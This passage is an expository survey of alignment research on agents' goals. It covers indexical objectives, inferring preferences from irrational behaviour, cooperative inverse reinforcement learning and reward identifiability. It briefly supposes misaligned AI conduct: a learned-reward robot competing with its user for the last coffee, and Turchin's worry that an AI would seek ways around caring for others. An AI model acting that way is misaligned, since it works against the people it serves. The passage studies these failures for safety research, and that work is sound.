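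*Eigenism* (Hendrycks 2026), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, treats identity as a graded pattern of information, which lets an agent care about its copies to a greater or lesser degree. The agent should add up the wellbeing of all entities, each multiplied by its connectedness c to the agent's own pattern. In the coin room, let coins stand for wellbeing, and let each copy have connectedness 1 to itself and c to the other. A's utility function is then a + cb and B's is ca + b. If c = 1, both functions are a + b and the copies agree about everything. If their experiences diverge and c falls below 1, A values (7, 3) above (3, 7) by 4(1 − c), and B values (3, 7) above (7, 3) by the same amount. At c = 0.8, each copy would still rather receive a coin than let the other have it, but A would give up four coins if B gained six.

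## Finding an agent's goals and learning human values, 2018 to 2026

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented on Skalse's post, asking "Why should I care about this result?" He suspected that he was missing some context from the summer programme. Nobody replied to his comment. Six days after the post appeared, he summarised it for other researchers and added that he wasn't sure what the point was.

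Working out an agent's goal requires facts that are not in its code. A machine that learns what a person wants, but loses track of who wants it, can end up competing with that person.

### What to find out besides the code

Suppose a prospecting robot runs a program with two steps. It compares the readings of its left and right sensors, turns towards the side with the higher reading and drives on. After an hour, it stakes a claim to the ground under it for "my owner", whose name it looks up on a chip in its body. The table shows what the robot tends to bring about if someone changes one part of the hardware but not the program.

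| Hardware | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Ann's name on the chip, metal detectors, normal motor cables | Ann owns ground rich in metal |
| Ben's name on the chip | Ben owns ground rich in metal |
| Moisture sensors instead of metal detectors | Ann owns wet ground |
| Left and right motor cables swapped | Ann owns ground poor in metal |

To work out this program's goal, an engineer must know what "my" refers to, where the inputs come from and what the outputs control. Changing the name on the chip gives two copies conflicting goals, as in Skalse's case, so Ann's robot and Ben's robot will race for the same seam of metal. Changing the sensors also gives two copies different goals, but these needn't conflict, because a robot looking for water can leave the metal to the other. Linsefors's reward learners also differed in their inputs.

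The missing facts are ordinary ones that the engineer can find by reading the chip and tracing the cables, or by swapping parts between two robots and watching what happens.

The robot with swapped cables is harder to describe. By Skalse's definition, it optimises for poor ground, because that is where it pushes things. Ann, who paid for a metal prospector, will say it is looking for metal but is broken. Both descriptions fit its movements, and tracing the cables doesn't show which is right.

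### Why behaviour is not enough

The same ambiguity affects people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and infers a reward function, which scores each action in each state. Most such methods assume that people choose the best action, apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. In 2018 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an observer cannot determine a person's reward function from behaviour without already knowing something about how that person plans.

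They describe a person by a policy π, which gives an action for every state. They split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's reasoning ability and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The observer in their proof knows π and the environment perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Every possible reward function still fits, because a planner can return π whatever reward function it receives.

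That planner looks contrived, so a preference for simple explanations might seem to exclude it. Suppose Clara drinks regular coffee every day except Monday, when she drinks decaf. Each row of the table gives an explanation that fits her behaviour perfectly. The last two columns show what a helper who accepted it would bring her.

| Clara's planner | Clara's reward | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
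| Picks what she likes best, but mixes up the jars on Mondays | Regular 1, decaf −1 | Regular | Regular |
| Picks what she likes best | 1 for whatever she actually drinks that day, 0 for anything else | Decaf | Regular |
| Ignores what she likes and follows her usual routine | 0 for everything | Anything | Anything |
| Picks what she likes least, but mixes up the jars on Mondays | Regular −1, decaf 1 | Decaf | Decaf |

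Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any pair that fits Clara contains enough information to compute her policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pair in which she never makes a mistake and the pair in which she cares about nothing each add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.

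The explanation on which Clara picks what she likes least reverses both parts of the one with the mixed-up jars. Mindermann and Armstrong define the reversed planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), which gives

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The reversed pair predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its two minus signs add very little code. A machine that looks for the simplest explanation therefore has almost no basis for choosing between giving Clara what she wants and giving her the opposite.

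These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a "reasonable" language, one that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign. They also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the simplest ones, partly because it has to include the details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

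A critic on LessWrong disputed the conjecture, arguing that the shortest way to write down a person's policy might be "planner p applied to reward R". A search for short programs would then find the true pair before it could build the contrived ones. The reply was that the true pair also contains information about how biased each choice is, and nobody knows a simple way to extract that information from the policy. The critic may be right, but the reversed pair would remain, because it is the true pair with two minus signs added.

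The critic suspected that the argument about minus signs would count against Occam's razor in general. Perhaps it would, but this does no harm in most sciences, because people want predictions from a theory and both versions make the same ones. But a helper keeps the reward function and discards the planner, so the sign matters a great deal. *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes between ascribing preferences to someone to predict them and ascribing preferences to satisfy them.

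Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. Armstrong later suggested treating regret as evidence of what someone really wants. If Clara grimaces every Monday and says that she used the wrong jar, the helper should bring regular coffee. In *Literature Review*, a survey of AI safety researchers' writing on human values, Turchin and Denkenberger object that someone might regret every choice, and regret would then reveal nothing about what that person wants.

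Skalse's gap concerns reference, while Mindermann and Armstrong's concerns inference. When Clara says "I want coffee", a helper has to know both who "I" refers to and whether to believe her. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other.

### Coffee for whom?

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had already described what happens when a machine gets the reference wrong, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee. If it adopts their reward function as its own, it will want coffee for itself, which is not what people want from the robot.

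The robot has learned the centred utility function V(w, i) correctly but evaluates it at the wrong position. It maximises V(w, robot), the coffee that the robot gets, when it should maximise V(w, Clara). If only one cup is left, the robot will compete with Clara for it, and learning V more accurately will only make the robot better at competing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this flaw easy to fix. They give the robot the permanent objective of optimising reward for the human, and model the situation as a two-player game with H (the human) and R (the robot). H knows a parameter θ that describes what she wants, while R starts with only a probability distribution over it. At each step both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and θ. The definition of the game fixes which player is the human, so "me" cannot shift from Clara to the robot when the robot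 learns her reward function. The robot gains nothing from drinking the coffee unless Clara wants it to.

Sharing a reward also gives the human, H, a reason to teach. In one of their examples, H values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If H acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below ½, with an average of ¼, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that takes this as a sign that she has little preference will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

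The robot can interpret the human's choice only if it knows how she plans. The shared reward determines whose preferences count, but the robot still can't infer those preferences from her behavior alone, because someone who made one of each item by mistake would look the same to it.

The game has one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave groups with competing objectives to later work. Suppose Clara and Ben each buy a robot with the program "optimise reward for my user", and both people want the last cup of coffee. The robots will compete for the cup even though neither wants coffee. Their shared program again contains an indexical, "my", but here it refers to a person rather than to a part of the robot.

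Giving Clara and Ben a single robot prevents the race but doesn't determine who gets the cup. Even if the robot knows both reward functions and both referents, it still has to weigh one person against the other. If it adds their rewards and the cup is worth 1 to Clara and 0.8 to Ben, Clara gets it. Doubling all of Ben's rewards doesn't change which choices are best for him, but the cup now counts as 1.6 and goes to Ben. Unlike the rewards of two copies, Clara's and Ben's rewards have no common unit, so someone has to choose how to scale them against each other.

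### Turchin's use of the post

Alexey Turchin cited Skalse's post in a 2019 essay, where he argued that "human values" are a useful way of describing people but not real objects inside them. One of his reasons was that most values centre on the person who has them. Someone who likes tasty food cares about eating it himself, and food he could never eat has no value for him. Turchin therefore thought an AI should aim at the same state of the world as its owner without adopting the owner's preferences. For example, it should help its owner find a sexual partner but not want one itself. He added that a person may know what he wants and still be unable to define who he is.

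This is the coffee case again, and Skalse's argument supports it directly. But Turchin cited the post a little later, as further reading on why values are hard to separate from a mind's knowledge, neural mechanisms, biases and policies. The post fits that point less well, since Skalse's copies have the same internal mechanisms and their goals differ because of something outside them.

Turchin also worried that an AI would see concern for someone else's wellbeing as a burden and look for ways around it. The post does not support this worry, because the copy that filled the other's box in the coin example had no selfish goal that could give it a reason to stop.

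### Skalse's later work

Skalse later turned from questions of reference to reward learning, the field that tries to infer reward functions from data such as people's choices. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), which he wrote as he was finishing a doctorate at Oxford, introduces a series of posts summarising his results. He aimed to give the field a theoretical foundation, and much of his work concerns which reward functions can be told apart using a given kind of data.

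Some differences never show up in behaviour. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from a state s to a state s′, where γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so over an endless run everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't affect that term. Its best policy stays the same, and an observer can't detect the change. Researchers call this potential shaping, and it is harmless to a helper who acts in the same environment, because both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

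Other differences can affect behavior only once the environment changes. Suppose a robot on wet ground reaches a battery in half of its attempts. A reward of 2 for each success and a reward of 1 for each attempt have the same average there, so they lead to the same choices. On dry ground, every attempt succeeds, so the first reward function gives 2 per attempt while the second still gives 1. A robot choosing between batteries and another task may then choose differently under the two functions.

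These results do not address indexical goals. They concern one agent in one environment, with a reward function that scores that agent's own actions, so the position i never changes. If a researcher watches only Left, the robot that fills the bin on its own back, then "more batteries in Left's bin" and "more batteries in the agent's bin" fit all of its behavior equally well. Right will carry batteries to Left's bin if she gives it the first goal, but will fight Left for the last battery if she gives it the second. She could tell which goal Left has by moving Left's program into Right's body and watching which bin it fills.
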